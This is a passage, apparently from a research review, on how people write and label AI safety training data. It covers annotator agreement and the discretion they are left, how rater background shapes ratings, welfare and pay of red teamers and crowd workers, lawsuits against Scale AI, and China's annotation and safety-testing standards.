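| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
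| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The kappas imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67% to 71%, so the percentages in every group are less impressive than they look. Detailed guidelines removed most of the remaining disagreement, but the short definition removed none. Workers who received the short definition were asked whether each post met it, but they apparently relied on their own views, since they disagreed about much the same posts as workers who gave their own opinion.

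The researchers deliberately chose posts that had split earlier annotators, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher. This also makes the agreement of 0.78 more impressive. It is good evidence that a task designer can remove much of an annotator's discretion by writing longer guidelines, though not that the view in the guidelines is correct. Röttger and colleagues add that every guideline has gaps, where annotators must use their own judgement.

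Disagreement among annotators is a reason to retrain them or rewrite the rules if the guideline is prescriptive, but it may be what the researcher hoped to find if the guideline is descriptive. The worst outcome is a dataset that neither applies one view consistently nor records the range of views. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data comes close to this, because the company invited workers to use their own ideas of harm but the dataset gives only one person's choice for each pair of responses.

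*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) suggests finding weak rules by having annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, information that most projects lose. If two people give an item opposite labels but cite the same rule, the rule probably needs rewriting. If they cite different rules, the designer may need to say which takes priority.

### Principles that agree, conflict or are silent

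Kappa measures how much annotators agree with each other. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) instead compares annotators' judgements with a list of principles, an approach based on legal theories of how much freedom judges have. It examines how often the principles leave the annotator a choice, and what the annotator does with it.

In the usual safety training task, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Let *a* be the annotator's preference, which is 1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for no preference. Let *c* be the preference that follows from a single principle, such as "avoid harm", on the same scale. The product *a* × *c* is 1 when both preferences are for the same response, −1 when they are for different responses, and 0 when either *a* or *c* is 0.

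Multiplying the preferences of two principles shows in the same way whether they clash. Every pair of responses therefore falls into exactly one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle has a preference, and no two principles clash.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles clash.
- **Indifference:** no principle has a preference.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to drink alcohol with a strong prescription painkiller. The principles, taken from an illustration by Buyl and colleagues, are "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "refer to experts".

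| First response | Second response | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Refer to experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the mixture can stop a person's breathing and suggests asking a pharmacist | Gives no information | 1 | 1 | 1 | Consensus |
| Gives the warning only | Suggests asking a pharmacist only | 1 | 0 | −1 | Conflict |
| Gives the warning | Gives the same warning in slightly different words | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifference |

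In the top row the principles have already decided, and an annotator who picks the second response goes against all three. In the middle row the annotator has to choose between being helpful and referring the user to an expert. In the bottom row the principles offer no help, so the choice could rest on style, habit or a coin toss. Discretion therefore exists in every pair without a consensus:

share of pairs with discretion = Pr(conflict) + Pr(indifference) = 1 − Pr(consensus).

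Buyl and colleagues use the word "arbitrary" for a choice that goes against a consensus. They measure how often this happens, leaving out pairs where the annotator has no preference:

arbitrariness = Pr(*a* × *c* = −1 for some principle *c*, given a consensus and *a* ≠ 0).

If 100 pairs include 50 with a consensus, 20 with a conflict and 30 with indifference, the annotator has discretion in the 50 without a consensus. An annotator who goes against the consensus in 10 of the other 50 has an arbitrariness of 20%.

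Conflicts reveal priorities. For any two principles *c* and *d*, the researchers calculate how often the annotator sides with *c* when the two clash:

supremacy of *c* over *d* = Pr(*a* × *c* = 1, given *c* × *d* = −1 and *a* ≠ 0).

If helpfulness conflicts with referral in 20 cases, and the annotator chooses the helpful response in 15, helpfulness has a supremacy of 75%. The researchers then turn these results into one weight per principle, much as chess ratings turn many games into one number per player. To compare two annotators, they rank each annotator's principles by weight and calculate the discretion discrepancy, which is the share of principle pairs that the two annotators put in opposite orders. It is 0% for identical rankings, about 50% for unrelated ones and 100% for reversed ones.

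More rules don't necessarily leave annotators with less discretion. Adding principles gives them guidance where there was none, but it also creates more chances for principles to conflict. Making a principle more specific can prevent conflicts but means it applies to fewer cases.

### Going against the principles

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset whose annotators separately judged which response was more helpful and which was safer. Neither dataset has a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers borrowed 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up rules for a chatbot with help from the public. They then had GPT-4o decide which response each principle favoured.

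Principles conflicted in about 15 to 20% of pairs. The rest had either a consensus or no guidance. In both datasets, each principle favored neither option in more than half of the pairs.

Besides the human choices, the researchers examined reward models, which learn from human choices to score responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those scores to train a language model. The researchers trained reward models on each dataset, used them to train two small language models, and asked the language models to choose between the same pairs of responses. In the table, discrepancy compares each model's priorities with those in the general human preferences.

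| Annotator | Arbitrariness, hh-rlhf | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, general preference | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model | 21.0% | 18.3% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
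| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

Annotators of hh-rlhf went against a consensus of the 21 principles in more than a quarter of cases, but they never saw those principles. The definition also counts it as a consensus when one principle favours a response and the other 20 favour neither. An annotator who rejected a response favoured only by "be obedient" would count as arbitrary, although many people would call that good judgement. The figure is better read as a measure of how far the annotators' choices differed from a particular list than as a rate of careless work.

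Arbitrariness was about half as high on PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators checked responses against 19 categories of harm. This fits the finding that annotators agree more when they have detailed guidelines, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

GPT-4o's near-perfect record points to a weakness in the method, because GPT-4o had also decided what each principle favoured and so was largely agreeing with itself. Deciding whether a response follows even one principle can take judgement. In the painkiller example, somebody could reasonably argue that "avoid harm" favours the direct warning in the middle row. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but it affects every number in the table.

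When principles conflicted in hh-rlhf, the human choices most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low, as expected in data about avoiding harm. No principle always won. The reward models trained for the study reproduced these priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not move closer to the human ranking. Llama-3's discrepancy on hh-rlhf rose from 69.0% to 71.2%, well within the margin of error.

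Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human discretion on to a language model. That is possible, but RLHF changes what a model writes, whereas they tested which of two responses it chose when asked. These small models may have been poor judges of responses. All the language models in the study are now old.

The wording of the question mattered too. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the discrepancy between human judgements of which response was better overall and which was safer was 32.1%, larger than the discrepancy between the overall human judgements and those of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o or Claude. Changing "better" to "safer" in the question may therefore alter the resulting priorities more than replacing the human annotators with a model.

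### Ratings that vary with background

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings that, unlike hh-rlhf, can show which workers had which priorities. They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and had 123 US raters from different ethnic and age groups judge the last reply in every one. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

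The company's safety experts, who define the guidelines for raters, also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and 4% safe when the majority called them unsafe. A dataset's content could therefore depend heavily on whether the company uses its experts' labels or the raters' majority vote.

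In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed these ratings together with ratings that people in the US and India gave to another 990 conversations. They found that ethnicity, gender and age affect ratings in combination, so the effect of gender, for example, can differ between ethnic groups. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Among Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The groups had only 23 and 25 members, and the researchers picked the example to illustrate their point, so most gaps are probably smaller.

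Harm ratings of images seem to vary with the rater's gender and ethnicity. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. They calculated how likely a rater from one group was to give a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The first two probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

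Background therefore affects ratings on average, but it predicts any one person's rating poorly. The overall reliability score, another measure of agreement, was only 0.24, so people also differed a great deal for reasons other than their group. The researchers had favoured images that divided earlier raters, which would have lowered the score. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also found that women gave higher harm scores than men. The gap barely changed after the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related items, so women's reactions to pictures of women can't be the main explanation.

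Korea Telecom assumed that detailed guidelines would stop its workers' demographics from affecting the data. The Twitter experiment partly supports this, because detailed guidelines did suppress personal opinion. But people trained in the safety policy had often disagreed about the images that Rastogi and colleagues selected, so training doesn't remove every difference.

Sincere differences are also hard to separate from bad work, as Aroyo and colleagues admit. Homan and colleagues identified unreliable raters partly by looking for people who disagreed with everyone else unusually often. They inspected each case by hand before removing anyone, but a careful rater with unpopular views would still have come under suspicion.

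### Telling mistakes from unclear rules and different values

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, name three sources of disagreement and propose a different remedy for each. A majority vote does not show which source is present. An operational failure, such as misunderstanding the task, calls for training and quality control. Policy ambiguity calls for a clearer policy. Value pluralism, where people hold different views of harm, calls for a discussion about whose views to include.

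Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often explain their decisions inaccurately. The researchers, at Apple and Harvard, instead try to infer each annotator's private rules from the labels:

1. GPT-4o lists the words and phrases in a dataset that matter for safety, and software merges them into a few hundred concepts, such as weaponry or ways of obtaining drugs.
2. Software marks which concepts appear in each text, without judging whether they are harmful.
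3. For each annotator, a simple model learns which concepts, or combinations of them, lead to the label "unsafe". It assumes that everything else is safe.
4. The researchers compare the models and look for rules that only one of them contains.

The first test used five language models as annotators. Any two of them gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of the BeaverTails responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances. One response they labelled differently stated what a drug courier typically earns, which is information about a crime but little help in committing one. The abstract gives the method's accuracy as over 80%, but most of the individual results for these five annotators were between 70 and 80%.

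In a more persuasive test, the researchers planted differences between two copies of GPT-4o by telling one to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. As expected, the rules unique to the first copy all concerned drugs, and those unique to the second all concerned weapons.

The researchers then modelled the human raters in DICES and compared each rater's rules with rules learned from the experts' labels. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. The instructions asked about the reply, so the researchers class this as an operational failure. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't settle either case, so these count as ambiguity.

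To study value pluralism, the researchers compared raters from different demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this exchange unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. For most groups, there were also rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not. Training only on the majority's labels would lose those objections.

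The method shows where people differ, but the researchers must decide why. A rater who dislikes changes of subject could be reading a vague policy in one of two reasonable ways, or could believe that chatbots have a duty to correct falsehoods. The evidence for the first explanation is no stronger than for the second. Oesterling and colleagues accept that the two are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Each example of a group difference also comes from a single conversation, in a set of only 350. The misreading of the task is the most useful finding, since a clearer instruction could fix it without anyone settling a moral question.

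### From labels to prompts

In all these studies, people judged existing material. Reviewing draft prompts is similar work, so the methods should transfer well to deciding what to include. An organiser could give the same 200 drafts to several reviewers, calculate a kappa for their decisions to keep or drop them, and investigate why they disagreed. The Twitter experiment suggests that reviewers would rely on personal taste if given only a one-line definition of a good prompt, and that detailed criteria would bring their decisions closer together.

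The measures of Buyl and colleagues would need more adapting. Reviewers could choose between two drafts of a prompt, and researchers could compare their choices with principles such as realism, severity and variety. But the value of a prompt depends on what the dataset already contains. A question about forged prescriptions might be the better of two drafts until the dataset has fifty similar questions.

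Measures of agreement are poorly suited to prompt writing. A prompt writer chooses among countless possible prompts, most of which never come to mind, rather than between two options. Agreement among writers also isn't a sign of quality. If twenty writers produced the same prompt, they would agree perfectly, but the dataset would contain only one test. A guideline that raises kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 is a success with annotators, but similar convergence among writers could ruin a dataset's coverage.

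The studies of ratings don't test whether people who find different things harmful also think of different prompts, though it is reasonable to expect that they do. In the STAR exercise, members of a targeted group and outsiders had similar success rates when they attacked the model, but their instructions had already named the group. The image study by Rastogi and colleagues directly compares prompt writers with annotators. Its images came from Adversarial Nibbler, whose participants had submitted every one as unsafe, but the researchers could still find many on which five trained raters disagreed with the participant or one another. Reviewers may therefore drop the work of prompt writers whose idea of harm is broader than their client's, and the finished dataset would not record the disagreement.

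## What support prompt writers and annotators receive

Prompt writers and annotators need both help with decisions and care for their well-being. Help with decisions includes training, examples, someone to ask about doubtful cases, a way to contest rejections, and explanations of them, without which writers learn nothing from a rejected prompt. Care for well-being includes warnings, informed consent, the right to skip material, counselling, limits on exposure and secure pay. An employer can provide one without the other, so a prompt writer may have a counsellor and still not know whether a worried parent's question belongs in a dataset about drugs.

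People who lack help with decisions have to guess or rely on their own opinions, as workers in the Twitter experiment seem to have done when they got only a short definition of hate speech. Without support for their wellbeing, prompt writers may avoid harms they find upsetting, which would leave gaps in the dataset. No published study appears to have tested this.

### Training, time and pay

For Communications Workers of America's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. Some workers have an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics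 among the workers' problems.

The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones earns $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour. A prompt writer in that position would have good reason to submit something similar to the last accepted prompt, since an unusual one takes longer to write and a reviewer might reject it.

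These figures cover data workers in general, including people who rate search results, so they don't show how many prompt writers lack training. A union also has an interest in documenting bad conditions, and workers with a grievance may be more willing to fill in its survey. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* covers prompt writers more directly. Its researchers contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 contractors for Outlier (a platform run by Scale AI) and its competitors. Nearly all of them helped to train language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating responses. They described reduced pay for overtime, which would penalise anyone who stopped to think about a difficult case.

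### Counselling that some workers don't use

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied people who moderate content, label data or do red teaming, most of them as full-time employees. Between June and August 2023, the researchers surveyed 67 people, including nine who did red teaming, and interviewed 22, including seven who did red teaming.

All 67 survey respondents said they had access to professional support such as therapy. Forty-eight had used it, including five of the nine red teamers. One interviewee did not feel affected enough to use it. Another, who did only occasional red teaming, was satisfied with walks or Tetris, which researchers have tried as a way to disrupt visual flashbacks. A third said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors", meaning staff supplied by outside firms, which fits poorly with the universal access reported in the survey.

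Red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful material, while most of the sample spent 30 to 40. Across all the jobs, people with longer unbroken periods of exposure tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between total weekly hours and poor sleep was 0.36. These correlations don't prove that the material caused the poor sleep, but they make limits on exposure a sensible precaution. On average, participants rated their sleep between fair and good and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts.

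Some of the most useful help came from colleagues. One red teamer worked through disturbing results with their team, and another's team divided the work by members' strengths. The second red teamer wanted people from many backgrounds to test a product, but worried about the long-term effect on those who repeatedly saw offensive claims about their own group. A content moderator said becoming hardened to harmful material could impair a person's judgement. If so, a lack of support could also affect labels, because an annotator who has stopped reacting to threats may mark more of them as safe.

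The people surveyed probably had better support than most data workers. Zhang and colleagues recruited partly through technology companies and their vendors, and a company that neglects its staff has little reason to circulate a survey about their well-being. The people most badly affected may also have already left the work. But those with bad experiences may have been more eager to describe them, so the results could be biased in either direction.

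Zhang and colleagues made eight recommendations, including honest job descriptions, adjustable tools and better career paths, and discussed them with 14 people in workshops. Only one participant identified as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer. Support can go unused if workers have to fit it around a quota. Another participant said they would be less likely to attend career events because the events would take time away from their required production hours.

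### Warnings and the freedom to stop

Crowd workers often have no employer to provide counselling, and they rely on the task designer to warn them about harmful content. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, 16 of them in industry. Nine had designed tasks that involved writing adversarial prompts.

Like prompt writers, the task designers had little support and mostly relied on their own judgement about warnings. One assumed that crowd workers had already seen the worst of the internet. Another worked out with colleagues how much harm was acceptable in each kind of content. Some thought an honest task description was warning enough, and one included terms such as "toxicity" in the task's keywords. Only one described a department that checked every part of a task before release. Another company had guidelines on informing workers, but a task designer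 there said there "would be no consequences" for failing to inform them.

Some task designers kept warnings vague because they feared putting workers off or influencing their answers. The second worry is partly justified in prompt writing, because a warning that mentions suicide and racism also hints at what the organiser expects. Prompt writers may then concentrate on those subjects, as they do on examples. But workers can't give meaningful consent to a task if they don't know what it involves.

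In the design sessions that Qian and colleagues held for *Worker Discretion Advised*, one worker found part of a task so sensitive that it caused stress, but felt there was "no option than to complete it". Several workers wanted partial payment if they stopped because of upsetting content. One task designer considered this reasonable, since the unfinished answers would still be useful. In *Locating Risk*, by contrast, a task designer told workers that they could leave at any time without harm to their standing, but those who left lost their pay.

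One worker reported earning $12.50 an hour for sensitive work, and several suggested $30 to $50, but some task designers feared that a premium would tempt people into tasks that would hurt them. A platform executive proposed letting workers choose between one harmful question and five extra harmless ones for the same money. Workers could then skip harmful questions without losing income, though they would have to do more work. The proposal depends on a supply of harmless tasks, and one worker said that explicit content had become almost impossible to avoid.

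The researchers also showed participants a sign-up form that asked whether they were willing to see sensitive content. One worker expected the platform to honour a "no". A platform representative said that such a question gives the company "some cover", and the form included a statement that the platform could not fully guarantee protection. Unless somebody checks which tasks workers receive after they answer, the question may protect the platform more than the workers.

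Complaints are an unreliable check because the people most upset by a task may not complain. One worker was too stressed to give feedback when a task designer asked for it. A task designer in the other study noticed that people who left a task early never saw the platform's feedback form. A task could therefore look acceptable because only people who finished it could comment.

Alice Qian led all three of these studies, and Jina Suh of Microsoft Research worked on each, so the studies' agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate research groups would be. The study of warnings also recruited some workers through task designers who volunteered to help, and careless task designers seem less likely to volunteer.

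### Playing the malicious part

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025), which Suh also co-wrote, argues that red teaming can cause a different kind of harm from content moderation. Moderators mostly judge existing material, while red teamers have to imagine what a malicious person would say, say it to the model, and keep trying until the model produces something harmful. One interviewee in *AURA* read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language. Zhang and colleagues also found that success at red teaming could make people feel worse about themselves.

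Pendse and colleagues begin with people who have taken part in violence. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. One possible explanation is moral injury, the guilt or shame people can feel after acting against their deeply held beliefs.

Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teaming can be stressful even though red teamers hurt nobody and know that the other party is a machine. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner and showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. Participants still showed signs of stress when they communicated with her only by text, but the reaction was weaker.

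This argument is by analogy and contains no new data on red teamers. The text-only result is the most relevant to chatbots, but stress during a short experiment is much less serious than lasting illness. Direct evidence from red teamers is scarce and mixed. Pendse and colleagues cite *AURA* and a newspaper article by two testers who described a deep emotional toll, but they acknowledge that Anthropic's red teamers felt positively about their tasks. Those positive feelings could also reflect self-selection, since people who disliked the work could stop and about 50 workers wrote most of the attacks. Playing the attacker could plausibly add a distinct kind of distress, but nobody seems to have compared red teamers with moderators who had similar hours and material.

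Pendse and colleagues match parts of the work to other professions and suggest practices to borrow from each.

| Profession | Shared part of the work | Suggested practices |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing a harmful character | Exercises to separate the person from the role, a separate username for red teaming, group discussion afterwards |
| Therapists | Facing harms that never run out | Varied assignments, and seeing the work as part of a wider effort |
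| Conflict photographers | Documenting disturbing scenes | Learning one's own signs of stress, rituals before and after work, staff who understand the job |
| Content moderators | Reviewing upsetting material repeatedly | Support from peers, less vivid images or sound, news of what the work achieved |

Most of these practices are cheap and unlikely to do harm, but they may not help prompt writers even if they have worked elsewhere. Even the evidence from moderators is mixed. In one study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to coworkers were less distressed, as were those who had mental-health services available. Using the services was not significantly associated with lower distress, perhaps because the most distressed people were the most likely to seek help.

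Contractors who work alone under confidentiality agreements can find it difficult to talk to colleagues. Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers at different companies could discuss their feelings without revealing any weaknesses they had found. They also propose a professional body, similar to an actors' union, that could bargain for time to recover and help contractors get health insurance.

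### Whether distress leaves gaps in a dataset

Distress might affect a dataset by changing which tasks people accept. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, one worker never wanted to do tasks involving sexual exploitation, and another had always disliked seeing violence. Distress might also change what people write once they have started a task. The nearest thing to evidence comes from a task designer in *Locating Risk*, who noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers adequately. The designer suggested that someone asked about a traumatic past might type a single word to avoid remembering it.

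But one person's recollection, with no comparison group, is weak evidence. Tired or hurried workers also write short answers, and the account doesn't show that anyone avoided a particular harm in an adversarial prompt. Pendse and colleagues cite research on how uncontrollable stress can limit creativity, and treat it as an open question whether better care would help red teamers find more weaknesses.

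Taking good care of workers could also create gaps in the data. Anthropic advised them to stay within their own tolerance, which may have left a gap on child abuse. This advice was right for the workers, but it meant the organiser needed another way to cover the subject.

Meeting a quota of prompts can hide how many writers opted out of a subject. Suppose 100 people are each assigned two prompts about sexual exploitation, and 60 of them opt out. If the other 40 write five each, the dataset still contains 200 prompts, but the number of writers has fallen from 100 to 40. Those 40 may be unusually hardened to the subject, or have little personal experience of the harm. An organiser who recorded how many people skipped each subject could notice this and look for willing experts instead of pressing reluctant workers to continue.

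Another way to protect writers is to give them a prepared list of prompts. One red teamer in *AURA* liked using such a list because it let them think "okay, I didn't come up with this". The list relieves the tester of some guilt, but whoever compiled it decides what the test covers. An employer that wants original prompts has to reduce writers' distress in some other way.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by randomly assigning prompt writers to two groups with the same instructions and hourly pay. One group would also get specific warnings, permission to skip subjects without losing pay, and access to a counsellor. The researchers would compare which harms each group covered, how many people wrote about each harm, and how detailed their prompts were. Withholding basic protection from the other group would be unethical, so the study would have to compare ordinary care with better care.

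### Lawsuits over distressing prompt work

In January 2025, six contractors who had worked on Outlier filed a proposed class action against Scale AI and two related companies in a federal court in California, according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*. All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month* reports the contractors' claim that they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse, without adequate psychological support. They also allege that the companies did not accurately disclose how disturbing the material would be, according to Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*.

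Workforce Bulletin, a law firm's blog for employers, describes contractors' allegations that they had hours-long conversations in which the AI kept generating follow-up questions about traumatic scenarios. The contractors say they developed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety. Their legal claims are negligence and violations of California's unfair competition law.

Scale disputed the claims, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a 2026 article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. The article mentions the suit over distressing prompts but no ruling or settlement, so the outcome was still unclear in late 2026. The complaint's claims are still allegations by six people, and can't establish what support other Outlier contractors received.

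The $12.5 million settlement is in a separate case about wages. It would go to people who did such work for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. A court has given it preliminary approval, and Scale denies liability. The original complaint alleged that the company took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and cut their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates. The settlement doesn't establish whether these claims are true, but if they are, a worker who paused over an unclear guideline could have lost pay for it.

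The monitoring is still in dispute. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about Outlier's collection of workers' data, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

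### Documented good practice

Some organisers provide psychological support, unlike most of the companies in the Chinese interviews, but most accounts of it come from the organisers themselves. One task designer in *Locating Risk* gave workers a helpline and online resources. Pendse and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of its work with outside red teamers, which stresses mental-health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Gray Swan's testers also had a contact to ask for help with decisions about risky actions.

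*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Cohere, contains one of the fuller descriptions of support for contractors. The contractors who labelled its two main datasets gave informed consent and received a content warning in advance. They could skip any item they found distressing. They also received an extra stipend for safety-related work and had access to mental-health support. These conditions are much better than those many crowd workers describe, and they show that a company can offer such support to people who are not employees.

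Cohere did not publish the size of the stipend, how many annotators skipped items or used the counselling, or whether annotators were paid for skipped items, which makes it harder to judge how well the arrangement worked. The statement appears to cover only the people who did the labelling. On the conditions of the Alice.io workers who wrote the prompts, it says only that the work followed that company's guidelines and regulations.

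## Laws, standards and company rules for safety data

Companies, standards bodies and governments all write rules about safety data. To compare how far those rules reach, it helps to ask whether they name the harms that the data must cover, set numbers or quotas, and instruct the people who write prompts or label responses, and whether anyone checks the resulting data. Even rules that list harms in detail can leave the wording of every prompt to the person who writes it.

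China probably has the most detailed state rules.

### China's 31 risks and 2,000 test questions

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) bans AI services from producing content such as pornography, ethnic hatred, harmful falsehoods and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Article 8 requires providers to write clear, workable annotation rules, train annotators and check samples of their work. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a laboratory that builds a model for its own research.

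In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued two national standards that add the detail, and both took effect that November. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654, covers the whole service. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2025), or GB/T 45674, covers the data that people label or write to train a model.

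An appendix to the services standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Providers build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each type.

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions per type | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
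| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as defamation | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | **31** | | **1,130** |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a provider with a bank of 2,000 can spread the other 870 as it likes. The list has no heading for illegal drugs. A drug question could go under "other content prohibited by laws" or under harm to a person's health. A provider could fill both headings without asking about drugs.

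Providers write their own questions, which gives them some control over their scores. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 17% of difficult questions and no easy ones. If all 2,000 questions are difficult, 83% of the answers pass, below the required 90%. If the provider uses easy questions for the 870 that the quotas leave open, the model fails only about 192 questions and 90.4% of the answers pass, even though both question banks meet every quota.

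Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. The second bank covers subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health, and is used to check for needless refusals, which skewed training data can cause.

Providers must also write their own procedures and criteria for recognising each of the 31 risks in an answer, so they decide, for example, whether a warning about mixing two drugs counts as harmful.

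The most specific requirement is that providers keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. A risk expert interviewed by Ren and colleagues worked from a list about half that long. The keyword and question counts appear in an appendix marked "for reference", while the 90% pass mark is in the main text.

### Four roles for annotators

The annotation standard deals mostly with training data. It requires the organisation in charge of annotation to write separate rules for ordinary data and safety data. The safety rules must explain, with examples, how to respond to a risky prompt and how to recognise a bad annotation. The organisation chooses the examples, so it could comply with one page of guidance or a hundred.

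The standard's examples are mild. One sample prompt asks how to download pirated software, and the approved response refuses, cites copyright law and suggests free alternatives. Another asks how to build a perpetual motion machine. Neither prompt is disguised or uses a cover story, so they are little help to someone writing a difficult adversarial prompt.

Annotators must complete training and pass an exam on the law, the annotation rules and the recognition of risks. The standard then divides the work among four roles:

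- An executor produces the annotation.
- A reviewer checks it, and cannot be the same person as the executor.
- An arbitrator makes the final decision when annotators disagree, and keeps a record of it.
- A supervisor spot-checks everyone's work.

Annotators have a named arbitrator to settle doubtful cases, which many data workers elsewhere lack. But a case reaches the arbitrator only if people disagree about it. If someone writes fifty drug prompts and makes every speaker a student, that choice affects the dataset but may not cause a dispute. The standard does not cover content warnings, counselling or pay.

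Each piece of safety data needs approval from at least one reviewer, and the organisation must discard any batch in which more than 5% of the safety data fails. Reviewers mainly check whether the response is safe and fits the prompt. They also check for repetitive language, but they have no criteria for judging whether an adversarial prompt is realistic or severe enough.

The quotas for training data are recommendations. Each type of risk should have at least 200 items, or 6,200 across all 31 types, and safety data should make up at least 3% of the dataset. The 3% share exceeds 6,200 items only when the dataset has more than about 207,000 items.

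The April 2024 draft of the annotation standard recommended that safety items make up 30% of a dataset. A dataset of a million items would have needed 300,000 safety items under the draft, compared with 30,000 in the final version. The draft names only three organisations, none of them a technology company, while the drafters of the final version include Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei. Cost may therefore have influenced the change, but neither text includes an explanation.

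Under the final version, inspectors examine annotators' training and exam records, whereas the draft would have had them pick annotators at random and test whether they understood the rules. Records are easier to inspect, but they are weaker evidence that an annotator can handle a difficult case.

### How recommended standards gain force

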